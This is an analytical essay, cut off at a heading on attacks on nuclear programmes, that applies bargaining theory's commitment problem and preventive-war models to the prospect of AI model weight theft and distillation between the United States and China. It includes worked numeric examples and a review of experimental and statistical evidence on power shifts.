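# AI model theft, sudden shifts in power and the commitment problem

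## What is a commitment problem, and how can it lead rational states to war?

A commitment problem arises when a deal that is better than war for both sides fails because one side will later have reason to break it. The idea comes from bargaining theory, which treats war as a failed negotiation over something two states both want. Political scientists use the idea to explain why a state sometimes attacks a rival that has done little except grow stronger.

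Some analysts now apply the same theory to artificial intelligence, since capable AI systems may add to a state's military and economic power. A company may spend hundreds of millions of dollars training an AI model, but the trained model is a file that a foreign intelligence service could in principle copy. In autumn 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House of Representatives' select committee on China, warned five American companies that such a theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI with a single click (Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Reuters). If Khanna is right, a theft might produce the kind of sudden shift in power that bargaining theory connects with war, although the theory requires more than such a shift.

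### Why fighting is a puzzle

War kills people and destroys property, and both sides know this before they start. Both could therefore do better by agreeing in advance to roughly the settlement that a war would produce, and sharing what the war would have destroyed. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, made their failure to do so the central puzzle. He argues that an explanation of a war must show what stopped the two sides from reaching a deal that both preferred to fighting, not just that one side expected to gain from the war.

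In a simple example with invented numbers, a leading state and a rival dispute something worth 1, such as control of a region. If they fight, the winner takes everything, and the rival's chance of winning, p, is 0.3. War destroys a fraction d of the stake, here 0.1, so the winner gets only 0.9.

- The rival can expect 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 from a war.
- The leading state can expect 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63.

These add up to 0.90, because the war destroys the other 0.10. Any peaceful division that gives the rival more than 0.27 and the leading state more than 0.63 is better than war for both, so the rival's share can lie anywhere between 0.27 and 0.37. This is the bargaining range. Its width is d, the fraction that war destroys, for any value of p, so a change in power moves the range without closing it. If the rival's chance of winning were 0.6, the range would run from 0.54 to 0.64. The rival would get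 much more, but the two states would still have no reason to fight.

In Fearon's example, two players are dividing $100, and each has an even chance of winning a fight that costs each of them $20. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them between $31 and $69. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes on the same model, points out that even a state certain to lose keeps some bargaining power, because it can still inflict losses on its opponent. He also shows that at most one state can prefer war to the existing division, and that the other will then prefer conceding something to fighting.

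The result assumes that there is one true probability of victory, even if the states disagree about it, that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that the stake is divisible. Fearon accepts that an indivisible stake could cause a rational war, but he doubts that many stakes are indivisible, since states can add money or link one issue to another. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, for example, and Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. The model also treats each state as a single actor that weighs its options carefully. Fearon does not claim that real governments are like that, and he thinks that irrational leaders, and leaders who enjoy the gains of war while others suffer the losses, matter a good deal. He sets them aside to find out why war could still happen without them.

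### Two ways for a deal to fail

Fearon finds two convincing answers. One is that states have private information and a reason to lie about it. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the rival has secretly improved its forces and puts its own chance of winning at 0.5, while the leading state still believes it is 0.3. The rival will then accept no less than 0.45 and the leading state will concede no more than 0.37, so no division satisfies both. The rival could say how strong it is, but the leading state would have little reason to believe it, because a weak rival would make the same claim to get a better deal. Hard proof might give away the rival's plan of attack.

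Fearon reads the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 this way. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even if it attacked at once. The two estimates add up to well over one. Japan knew more than Russia did about the quality of its own army and about Russian weaknesses in the region, but it could not simply tell Russia this, because the Russians would not have believed it and explaining the war plan would have ruined the plan.

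The other answer is the commitment problem, which can lead to war even when both states are fully informed. Suppose both know that the rival's chance of winning will rise from 0.3 this year to 0.6 next year and stay there. If the leading state fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 of the benefits in this and every later year. If it waits, fighting will be worth only 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 a year, and the rival can push its share down to about that level without fighting. The rival would probably lose a war this year, so to avoid one it offers to keep the present division for good. Both would prefer that arrangement to war. But the leading state can foresee that next year the rival will gain by demanding more, and that it will then do better to give in than to fight. Whether it attacks now depends on how large the shift is compared with the costs of war, and on how much the rival can hand over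 before the shift happens.

Fearon points out that the leading state has a commitment problem too. If it could bind itself to fight next year rather than yield, the rival could not exploit its new strength, and the leading state would have no reason to start a preventive war. But it cannot credibly promise this, because fighting next year would be worse for it than yielding.

This second explanation depends on international anarchy, meaning the absence of any authority that can enforce agreements between states. A court with power over both states could hold the rival to its promise, which would remove the reason for war. But it would not solve the problem of private information. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal literature, explain that when states know different things about their relative strength, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, even if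 they can sign a binding treaty. Similarly, people go to trial over disputes they could have settled more cheaply, even though a court would enforce any settlement.

A commitment problem can arise without bad intentions. The leading state in the example may understand the rival perfectly and be sure that it does not seek conquest, yet still distrust it because of the incentives it will face next year. Real disputes usually involve both doubts about intentions and a commitment problem. Those doubts can make the commitment problem worse, but reassurance about motives alone will not remove it.

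Sometimes a concession itself shifts the balance of power. In 1939 Stalin asked Finland for some small islands that he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they feared he would use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Fearon treats this as a commitment problem too, because an enforceable promise to stop at the islands might have suited both sides.

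### Preventive and preemptive war

Baliga and Sjöström distinguish the fears behind preemptive and preventive war, which people often confuse in ordinary speech. A state starts a preemptive war to gain the advantage of striking first, usually because it thinks an attack is close. It starts a preventive war to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

Fearon illustrates preemption with two gunslingers in a place with no sheriff. Each prefers peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. States face the same problem when striking first gives a large advantage. If, in the earlier example, the rival wins with chance 0.4 when it strikes first but only 0.2 when the leading state does, a surprise attack is worth 0.36 to the rival and 0.72 to the leading state. These add up to 1.08, which is more than there is to share, so no division gives both states a reason not to attack.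 This can happen without any change in either state's long-run power. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often large enough to rule out every deal. He notes that even the leaders of July 1914, who held strong views about the benefits of attacking, had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks it more likely that these advantages narrow the bargaining range and so make other problems harder to solve.

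Fearon thinks preventive motives are more common. In his model, a declining state attacks because "it fears the peace it will have to accept", whereas the usual view is that it expects the rising state to attack it later. But a later war would be costly for the rising state too, and that state can get most of what it wants by bargaining from strength. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had gone on to take Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough of the oil the United States depended on to bargain very hard.

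The leading state may also fear a future attack, but the preventive argument holds even without that fear, so it applies to many more cases. A government that lost its lead in AI could be quite sure that its rival would never attack and still expect to give up a good deal on trade, territory or the protection of allies.

### What a thief would take

A modern AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. RAND's (2024) study of how to protect weights describes them as the end product of everything expensive in AI development: computing power, data and the developer's improvements in method. A thief avoids those expenses, but needs computing power to run the copy, as well as the model's architecture, the design that specifies how the numbers fit together. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights and thinks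 a thief might be able to infer it from them.

Training a model costs far more than running it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens (word fragments) with a finished model. At that price, GPT-4's training budget would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. Newer models have long since overtaken both, but a thief who copies a model still avoids the cost of training it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating advanced AI, calls possession of the weights functionally equivalent to having trained the model. This is about right for using the model as it stands. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) makes the narrower claim that in some but not all cases, the weights would allow full use of the model at a tiny fraction of the training cost.

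The need for enough computing power is also a real constraint. Running the many thousands of copies that an army or an economy might want takes far more hardware than running one copy to answer questions, and chips are scarce in China. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could supply 16,000. Even with enough chips, a state must fit a model into weapons, intelligence work or industry before the model adds much to its power. The time this takes is the conversion lag.

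Weights also differ from the knowledge of how to make them. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that weights are a single digital object, while training methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The methods remain useful for building later models. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A state that steals only the weights gets one very good model, which will become outdated. If it also steals the methods, it may be able to build the successor, although the weights alone can reveal some of the methods. Model theft here means copying the weights against the owner's will, with or without the methods.

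Much of what officials call theft is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher", as Just Security explains. The developer acquires part of the teacher's capability without access to its weights. It may send a rival's model millions of queries and train on the replies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The technique is common, and Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, noted that Google distils its own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is over companies that distil competitors' models without permission. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of having extracted billions of tokens this way since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel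 agencies warn* (2026). Senior American officials have called the practice "stealing", Transformer reports. Distillation transfers capability gradually and only in part, and how large a part is uncertain. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to extraction from American models, while Transformer, writing about the Chinese model Kimi K3, says that nobody outside knows how much of its ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' own ingenuity.

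Distillation is therefore part of the gradual diffusion of AI capability, which also happens through published research, open models that anyone can download, hiring and independent discovery. This diffusion is already faster than that of most military technology. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones. By contrast, few thefts of model weights are known, according to Alper's report. RAND counted one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recovered.

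### Who declines, and what would have to be true

When a rival steals AI models from the leading state, the leading state stands to lose relative power. In the bargaining model, the leading state is therefore the declining state, even if it is still the stronger one, and the rival is the rising state. Much writing on AI and preventive war reverses these roles. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a United States that pulls far ahead in AI and cannot convince its adversaries that it would leave them alone, so they are tempted to attack before it is too late. Both situations can exist together, because a rival that fears the leading state's rise has a good reason to steal its models, which gives the leading state a reason to fear theft.

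Theft would create a commitment problem serious enough to cause war only if the resulting shift in power were large, fast and anticipated. The shift must be large compared with what a war would destroy, because a state would do better to accept a small loss of influence than to fight over it. It must also happen before the two states can adjust their bargain in small steps. And the leading state must see it coming while there is still something to prevent. This last condition is hard for theft to meet, because a competent thief tries to leave no trace and a government that does not know it has lost a model cannot react to the loss, although it can still fear a future theft.

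## How large must a shift in power be, and does it matter how fast it comes?

How large a shift must be to cause a war depends on what the war would cost, how patient the leading state is and which state sets the terms of the bargain. Under one set of standard assumptions, a rise of two percentage points in the rival's chance of winning is enough. Under another, the rise must exceed eleven points, and even a twenty-point rise need not cause a war if it comes slowly enough.

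Patience matters because a war today affects every later year. Formal models represent patience with a discount factor, δ, which is how much a state values next year's benefits relative to this year's. If δ is 0.95, a benefit loses 5 per cent of its present value for each year of delay and half of it after about 14 years. A stake that yields 1 a year for ever is then worth 1/(1 − δ) = 20 in total. If δ is 0.99, the same stake is worth 100, and a benefit takes about 69 years to lose half its value.

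All the numbers in the examples are invented to show how the models work. They are not estimates of anything about the United States or China.

### A test with a one-off cost of war

Fearon sets out a simple model of preventive war in his 1995 article. Each year the rival demands a share of the stake, and the leading state either accepts or fights. The rival's chance of winning a war is p₁ this year, rises to p₂ next year and stays there. If they fight, the leading state suffers a one-time loss of c, and the winner decides how to divide the stake in every later year.

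Suppose p₁ is 0.3, p₂ is 0.5, δ is 0.95 and c is 1, so the war costs as much as the whole stake is worth in one year.

- If the leading state fights this year, it has a 0.7 chance of a prize worth 20 and pays 1, so it can expect 0.7 × 20 − 1 = 13.
- A war next year would be worth only 0.5 × 20 − 1 = 9 to it, which is the same as 0.45 a year. The rival can therefore demand 0.55 of the stake next year and every year after that, and the leading state will give in.
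- To avoid an attack this year, the most that the rival can do is let the leading state have the whole stake until next year. Waiting is then worth 1 + 0.95 × 9 = 9.55.

Since 13 is more than 9.55, the leading state attacks. In general, it attacks when

(1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c > 1 + δ(1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − δc.

The left side is the value of fighting now. On the right are one year of the whole stake and then whatever the stronger rival will leave. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and cancelling gives Fearon's condition:

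δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

In the example, the left side is 0.175 and the right side is 0.0025, so the condition holds easily. It would hold even if the rival's chance rose only from 0.3 to 0.32. With δ at 0.99, a rise to 0.304 would be enough. In this model, a patient leading state attacks over almost any rise it can foresee, even though it loses a full year of everything in dispute by going to war.

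The cost of war, c, affects the condition so little because waiting only delays an equivalent loss. Next year the rival will demand so much that the leading state is no better off than if it had fought then and incurred c. Delaying that loss by a year is a small gain to a patient state, which accounts for one factor of 1 − δ. The other arises because the state incurs c once but keeps the winnings for ever, so the cost is small when spread over all those years.

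### A test with a lasting cost of war

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* gives a more general test, which applies wherever two parties divide a stream of benefits, cannot bind themselves to future divisions, and can each use force to secure a share, though using force destroys part of the total. Powell finds the same structure in models of coups, long civil wars and laws that a governing party deliberately makes hard to repeal.

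The test rests on a limit to what the rival can credibly promise. However the two states bargain, the rival will never settle for less later than it could get by fighting. If the leading state waits, it can therefore get at most everything this year and, from next year on, everything except what the rival could get by fighting. If attacking now is worth more than that, no credible promise will stop the leading state from doing so.

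Powell usually assumes that war destroys a fraction d of the benefits in every later year, as in the bargaining example with d at 0.1. With the same rise in the rival's chance from 0.3 to 0.5, and δ at 0.95, the leading state compares two amounts:

- Fighting now gives it 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 a year, or 12.6 in total.
- From next year the rival could get 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 a year by fighting, so the leading state can keep at most 0.55. Waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.95 × 0.55 × 20 = 11.45.

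It attacks here too, but the margin is much narrower. The general condition is

(1 − d)(δp₂ − p₁) > d.

The left side measures how much the rival's prospects in a war improve by waiting a year. The right side is the surplus, the part of the stake that peace saves. In the example, the left side is 0.158 and the right side is 0.1. For a very patient state, with δ close to 1, the condition becomes that the shift must exceed d/(1 − d). If war destroys a tenth of the stake, the rival's chance of winning must rise by more than 0.11. If war destroys a fifth, the rise must exceed 0.25, and if it destroys 0.3, the rise must exceed 0.43. Once war destroys half of the stake, no shift is large enough, because a probability cannot rise by more than 1. Nuclear weapons could raise d that far, so they matter a great deal to the argument.

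No deal is possible because the rival can't hand over enough this year. To keep the peace, it would have to give up the whole stake this year plus another 1.15 years' worth, which is the gap between 12.6 and 11.45. It will be able to hand over the extra later, but nobody can make it keep a promise to do so. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, compares the problem to a shortage of ready cash. In his model the amount to be divided varies from year to year, and war is more likely in a bad year, when the rival has less to offer. Loans or foreign aid could help by letting it offer more at once.

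The same test applies to first-strike advantages. Suppose again that the rival has a 0.4 chance of winning if it attacks first and a 0.2 chance if the leading state does. A state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the opportunity to strike first, which lowers its own chance of winning by 0.2 even though neither side's forces have grown. Powell shows that a patient state will not accept this drop if it is greater than d/(1 − d), which is 0.11 here. Preemptive and preventive war therefore have a common cause, which is that a state can get less by force if it waits.

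### Who sets the terms

The two conditions differ partly because war causes a one-time loss in one model and a permanent loss in the other. As δ approaches 1, a one-time loss shrinks towards zero as a share of all future benefits, but a permanent loss of a tenth of the stake remains a tenth however patient the state is.

The models also differ in who makes the offers. In Fearon's model, the rival makes every demand and takes the whole surplus from peace, so next year the leading state gets only what a war would be worth to it. In Powell's version, the leading state makes the offers and keeps the surplus, so it has something to lose by fighting. He describes this bargaining power as a cushion against a loss of military power.

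The table shows how large δp₂ − p₁ must be before the leading state attacks, for each combination of the two kinds of cost and the two ways of bargaining. The cost is either a one-off cost of 1 to each state or a lasting loss d of 0.1.

| Cost of war | Who makes the offers | Threshold | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off | Rival | c(1 − δ)² | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |
| One-off | Leading state | c(1 − δ)(1 + δ) | 0.0975 | 0.0199 |
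| Lasting | Rival | (1 − δ)d/(1 − d) | 0.0056 | 0.0011 |
| Lasting | Leading state | d/(1 − d) | 0.1111 | 0.1111 |

With δ at 0.95, changing who makes the offers moves the threshold by a factor of 20 or more, while the kind of cost hardly matters. A very patient leading state doesn't need a large shift before it attacks, unless war does lasting damage and that state sets the terms.

Nobody can measure well how real states share bargaining power, so Powell's condition is most useful as an upper limit on the size of shift that peace can survive. He calls it a sufficient condition, meaning that war is certain when it holds, whoever makes the offers. When it does not hold, peace is possible but depends on how much of the surplus the leading state can keep. A rival that has just caught up in an important technology may be well placed to dictate terms, and a shift well below the limit could then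 lead to war.

### A jump compared with a slow rise

Both conditions compare this year with next year, so they suit a sudden jump. If a rise of 0.2 is spread over five years, each yearly step of 0.04 may be small enough to pass the test without the whole rise being safe, because the leading state can look more than one year ahead.

The reasoning behind Powell's test extends to any period. Suppose that the leading state considers waiting k years, by which time the rival's chance of winning will have reached p₂. At best it has the whole stake until then, and afterwards everything above the value of war to the rival. Peace cannot last the k years if fighting now is worth more than that:

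(1 − p₁)(1 − d)/(1 − δ) > (1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) + δᵏ[1 − p₂(1 − d)]/(1 − δ).

The first term on the right is the value of the whole stake for k years, and the other is the value of what remains for the leading state after that. Multiplying by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

(1 − d)(δᵏp₂ − p₁) > d.

This is the earlier condition with δᵏ in place of δ. The table applies it to the rise from 0.3 to 0.5 with d = 0.1, so war is certain if the test value is above 0.1.

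| δ | Time the rise takes | Test value | Value of fighting now | Most that waiting can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | One year | 0.158 | 12.60 | 11.45 |
| 0.95 | Five years | 0.078 | 12.60 | 13.04 |
| 0.99 | One year | 0.176 | 63.00 | 55.45 |
| 0.99 | Five years | 0.158 | 63.00 | 57.21 |

With δ at 0.95, spreading the rise over five years makes peace possible. The leading state can have up to five years of the whole stake before its position weakens, and those years are worth more to it than the better long-term share it could win by fighting. A state with δ at 0.99 cares less about the next five years than about the decades after them. It attacks immediately, even though the one-year test, applied to the first step from 0.3 to 0.34, gives only 0.033, which would suggest no danger.

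The value of 0.158 appears twice because time enters the test only through δᵏ, and 0.99⁵ is almost exactly 0.95. A five-year rise therefore gives almost the same result for the more patient state (δ = 0.99) as a one-year jump does for the less patient one (δ = 0.95). Whether a rise is fast or slow depends on how far ahead the leading state is looking. The rise must take at least four years to fail the test if δ is 0.95, and at least twenty if δ is 0.99.

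Krainin (2015) similarly finds that relatively slow shifts can cause preventive war if they are persistent. He presents this as a link between bargaining models, which had stressed sudden changes, and the older power transition theory, which traces major wars to a challenger's long rise towards the strength of the dominant state. His finding also qualifies the claim in Powell's article that large, rapid shifts lead to war. They do, but a large, slow shift can have the same effect on a patient state.

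Krainin also finds that a shift in power may cause war only after some delay. Suppose both states know that the rival's chance of winning a war will stay at 0.3 for three more years and then jump to 0.5. The leading state does better to wait until just before the jump than to attack early, because each year of peace saves what a war would have destroyed. Several quiet years after a warning about a rival's progress would therefore be weak evidence that the danger had passed.

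Even when a slow rise fails the test, peace depends on how the two states bargain. In the five-year example with δ at 0.95, suppose the rival makes all the demands. It can give up the whole stake this year, but next year it will offer the leading state only what war would then be worth, given a 0.66 chance of winning. Waiting is therefore worth 12.29 to the leading state, less than the 12.6 it would get by fighting now. On these terms, the leading state would accept the rise only if it took ten years instead of four, or 49 years instead of twenty with δ at 0.99.

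Suppose that diffusion would raise the rival's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.5 over five years in any case, and that a stolen model would produce the same rise within one. If δ is 0.95 and the leading state sets the terms, the prospect of theft makes war certain where peace could otherwise hold. If δ is 0.99, the leading state would attack to stop the diffusion even without the prospect of theft. These results suggest that theft matters most when the leading state is patient enough to fight over a jump but not over a slow rise to the same level. Theft also matters only if the rival can use the model quickly, since a long delay in turning the model into power would make the rise slow.

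### When power changes through concessions

In all these examples the rival grows stronger whatever the leading state does. Power can also shift because one state gives the other something that strengthens it, such as the islands that Stalin wanted from Finland. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models this case with two states that bargain repeatedly over territory. The more territory a state holds, the better its chances in a war, so a state that concedes territory is weaker in the next round.

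Fearon finds that the weaker state does not fight at once, even though giving up anything now means giving up more later. This holds provided that its chance of winning changes continuously, so that a small enough loss of territory produces only a small loss of power. Yielding a slice of territory leaves the state slightly weaker next year, but if the slice is small enough, another year of peace with the remaining territory makes up for that. In each round, the state making the demands can therefore find a slice that the other is just willing to yield.

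This process can be very slow. Suppose that a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, and that the other state would lose from a war the equivalent of one year's worth of all the territory. The first state can then take c(1 − δ)² of the territory each year, the same quantity as in the 1995 condition. With δ at 0.95, that is a quarter of 1 per cent, so a state that starts with 30 per cent of the territory would need about 280 years to take the rest.

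In this model, if a little more territory greatly improves a state's chances of winning a war, the state that starts with more will eliminate the other, or nearly so, without fighting. If extra territory helps less, concessions tend to lead to a stable division in which neither state is much stronger. Fearon shows that this pattern depends little on who makes the offers.

War becomes possible when power jumps, for example because the territory includes a mountain pass or river crossing that gives whoever holds it a sudden military advantage. The stronger state could gain a little more land without fighting if it could credibly promise not to exploit that advantage, but it cannot. If it already prefers war to the present border and the other state is patient enough, the two will fight. The same can happen if the states can divide the territory only into fixed pieces. However small the pieces,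 a sufficiently patient state will fight rather than give one up to a dissatisfied opponent.

In Fearon's model, a jump in power of any size can lead to war. Powell thinks this result would be important if it held generally, because rivers and mountain ranges are common, so small jumps in power should be too. But he attributes part of it to the one-off loss from war, which becomes negligible for patient states. If war does lasting damage and the state that must give ground sets the terms, he finds that the jump must again be at least d/(1 − d), or 0.11 if d is 0.1. If the dissatisfied state sets the terms, a jump of any size can still lead to war.

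Gradual change keeps the peace in Fearon's model of small concessions but can cause war in Krainin's model of slow shifts, because the models differ in who controls the change. A state that is giving up territory can refuse the next concession, and it keeps its current power while it decides. When a rival is growing through its own industry or research, the state has no concession to refuse, and its position weakens while it waits.

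Advances in AI can shift power with or without the leading state's consent. If the leading state allows its companies to sell a rival a few more advanced chips each year, it is making small concessions that it can stop. If the rival's own researchers improve their models, the leading state does not control the shift. Theft also happens without its consent and may shift power suddenly, so it can lack both of the features that keep the peace in Fearon's model. But the rival chooses whether to steal, which raises further questions about when to attack and what to negotiate over.

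### What the models assume

Like the basic bargaining model, these models treat each state as a single actor. Powell relaxes this assumption in a model where a governing faction shares the country's benefits with an opposition, and winning a war improves the government's chance of staying in office. This shift in power between the factions can cause a war even if power between the two countries does not shift. Suppose that the government must give the opposition a fifth of the benefits, and that it has an even chance of keeping power in peacetime, which a victory would raise to 0.9. Suppose also that the country has an even chance of winning and that war destroys a tenth of the stake. The country as a whole would prefer any share above 0.45 to war, but the government will accept no less than 0.67. The other state will offer at most 0.55, so they fight.

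Governments may also be less patient than the countries they lead. A leader who expects to leave office in three years has little reason to start a war now over the balance of power twenty years from now, which would make slow shifts less dangerous than the table suggests. But the same leader might concede too much in exchange for a few years of peace.

The models assume that both states know p, both now and later. This is a strong assumption for AI, since nobody knows how much a given AI model would add to a country's chance of winning a war. If the two states disagree about it, they face a private information problem as well as the commitment problem. Powell deliberately leaves uncertainty out to find out what can cause war without it. He also doubts that better information always helps. Between 1938 and 1939 Britain learned more about what Hitler wanted, which made its leaders less willing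 to accommodate him. Similarly, proof that a stolen model was extremely useful could remove a leading state's doubts about how much it stood to lose.

In these models, the winner of a war also keeps the stake for ever, and the loser never recovers. An attack on a rival's data centres would probably achieve much less, because the rival could rebuild them and might have copies of the model elsewhere. In the one-year jump with δ at 0.95, fighting gives the leading state 0.63 a year, while waiting gives it 1 in the first year and 0.55 a year after that. If the war's outcome is temporary and the leading state then drops back to 0.55, the war is worth fighting only if the outcome lasts at least seven years. This calculation favours war, because it assumes that the damage is temporary too. A war that would delay the rival by only two or three years would not be worth fighting, however sudden the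 shift.

Powell also questions whether power often shifts by as much as his own stricter test requires. A state that sees its position weakening can spend less on consumption and more on arms, which should offset at least part of the change. A leading state that expected to lose its advantage in AI could likewise buy more conventional weapons or more computing power.

But Powell shows that such spending can itself be a reason for war, even if power never shifts. If two patient states must arm forever to deter each other, at least one of them will prefer to fight when the arms cost more each year than a war would destroy. With d at 0.1, that means military spending of more than a tenth of their combined resources. President Eisenhower considered something like this in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United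 States to war or to some form of dictatorship. He wrote that the country might then have to ask whether it had a duty to future generations to start the war at the best moment it could choose.

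## What does the record of past power shifts show?

Experiments and statistical studies find that fighting becomes more likely when one side expects to lose power. But the effect is much weaker than the models predict, and some very large shifts have happened without states going to war over them.

The theory is hard to test because, in its models, a decision to fight depends on what leaders expect the balance of power to be in later years and how much they care about those years. Leaders rarely write either down, whereas historians can count a country's soldiers and steel mills. Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, notes that several scholars had thought leaders' time horizons important to preventive war but had found no good way to measure them. He therefore ran a laboratory experiment, in which he could set the time horizon directly.

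### Experiments with shifting power

Tingley turned Fearon's model of preventive war into a game for 72 students. In each round, two anonymous players divided a sum worth one dollar. The proposer made an offer, and if the responder refused it, a computer drew a winner, who took the whole dollar in that round and in every later one. Refusing also cost each player 20 cents. The proposer's chance of winning the draw was 0.3 in the first round and 0.7 after that, so the proposer represented the rival and the responder represented the leading state.

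After each round, the computer randomly decided whether the pair would continue. Half of the students played a short game, with a 0.3 chance of another round, and the other half played a long game, with a 0.7 chance. The chance of another round serves as the discount factor, because players have more reason to care about future rounds when they expect more of them.

Fearon's model makes opposite predictions for the two games:

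- In the short game, a responder can expect 0.80 from fighting in the first round. Accepting an offer of 0.73 is worth the same, once the small gains from later rounds are included, so the proposer should offer 0.73 and the responder should accept.
- In the long game, fighting in the first round is worth 2.13 to the responder. Accepting is worth at most 1.56, even if the proposer gives up the entire first dollar, so the responder should refuse every offer.

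The students' behaviour was far less clear-cut. Each student played 11 opponents and then played a second set of games. The table shows how often responders refused the offer in the first round.

| Offers | Set of games | Refused in the short game | Refused in the long game |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | First | 55% | 54% |
| All | Second | 51% | 63% |
| At least 0.7 | First | 24% | 43% |
| At least 0.7 | Second | 35% | 61% |

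Across all offers, refusal rates did not differ between the two games in the first set. In the second set, responders refused 12 percentage points more often in the long game. A gap at least that large would arise by chance 8 per cent of the time, on a one-sided test. The evidence is stronger for generous offers, where the gap in the second set was 26 points and the probability was below 1 per cent. So a longer future did make people more willing to fight, as the model predicts, but by much less than the 100 points it predicts.

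In the short game, about half of the first rounds ended in a fight, although the model predicts none. This was partly because the proposers offered too little. Their average offer was 0.56 in the first set and 0.63 in the second, well below 0.73. In the second set, about two-thirds of the responders who were offered at least 0.7 accepted. A real rising state could also offer too little to keep the peace, even when it is able to offer enough, because it underestimates how much its opponent stands to lose.

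In the long game, more than a third of the responders accepted an offer when fighting would have earned them more. The difference between the games grew with practice, so Tingley thinks people behave more as the model predicts when they understand their situation better. He also had a class of game theory students play the long game, some before a lecture on repeated games and some after. Those who played after the lecture were about 9 per cent more likely to refuse an offer, but the margin of error runs from 5 per cent less likely to 25 per cent more likely, so the lecture may have made no difference.

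Power shifted by the same amount in both of Tingley's games, so his experiment tests the effect of patience, not of the shift itself. Quek (2017), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, isolated the commitment problem and found that it sharply increased conflict. When power was shifting, whether the players also had private information made no significant difference, though an experiment can miss a modest effect. These results suggest that an expected loss of power can lead people to fight even when neither side is hiding anything.

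Experiments like these can show whether people respond to the incentives in the models when they know all the relevant numbers. Tingley's students had to answer every question in a quiz on the rules before starting, and their screens displayed the chance of winning in each round. No government would have such information about a rival's future use of AI.

The experiments cannot show how often a government would start a war. A student who chose to fight lost 20 cents, had no colleagues or voters to persuade, and moved on to a new opponent when the game ended. In the long game, a fight cost the pair only about 12 per cent of the total they could expect to divide, while a war between nuclear powers might destroy a far larger share. Tingley accepts that military officers or political leaders might fight more or less often than students. He expects a more conservative group to fight more, because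 earlier research found that conservatives are more likely to support preventive action. But a longer future made students more willing to fight, and he sees no reason why it would make such people less willing.

### Wars and disputes since 1816

Preventive and preemptive wars make up between 19 and 33 per cent of the 79 major wars between states since the Napoleonic Wars, depending on how they are defined. This range doesn't measure how often shifts in power lead to war, because it leaves out the shifts that ended peacefully.

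*Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (Bell and Johnson, 2015) compares pairs of states that went to war with pairs that did not. Earlier studies had mostly measured how power actually changed, but the theory is about what leaders expected. Bell and Johnson therefore built a statistical model to forecast each state's future power and used the forecasts as a proxy for leaders' expectations. When a state's forecast chance of winning a future war rose, the other state in the pair became more likely to start a war against it. This supports the theory better than a general link between changing power and conflict would, because it identifies the declining state as the attacker. But a forecast made with modern data may differ from what leaders believed at the time.

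*Commitment Problems*, a chapter in an online teaching text, finds that a dispute between two states was more likely to begin in a given year when their relative power shifted more over the following year. The effect was statistically clear but, according to the chapter, negligible in practice. The data cover pairs of states from 1816 to 2010 that were close together or included a major power. The chapter measures how much the ratio between their capabilities changed from one year to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. If two equally strong states became unequal within a year, with one a quarter stronger than the other, the score would be 0.2. The average was 0.08, and half of all scores were 0.05 or lower.

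This result is weaker evidence against the theory than it may appear. The disputes include threats and shows of force as well as wars, and many of them had little to do with long-term power. The chapter also looks only one year ahead, although a patient state may fight over a shift that takes much longer. On the other hand, part of the small link may arise because disputes cause changes in power. For example, a dispute that begins this year can lead one side to expand its army, which changes the balance of power next year.

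The capability index behind these figures combines military spending, military personnel, iron and steel output, energy use and population. It measures power in the industrial age better than power from AI, since a state could steal an extremely capable model without its score changing immediately.

Studies of this kind also have trouble accounting for shifts that the threat of preventive war deterred. A state that expects an attack if it starts a weapons programme may not start one, and the data then contain neither a shift nor a war. The largest and most visible shifts may be missing for this reason, which would make power shifts look safer than they are.

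### Attacks on nuclear programmes

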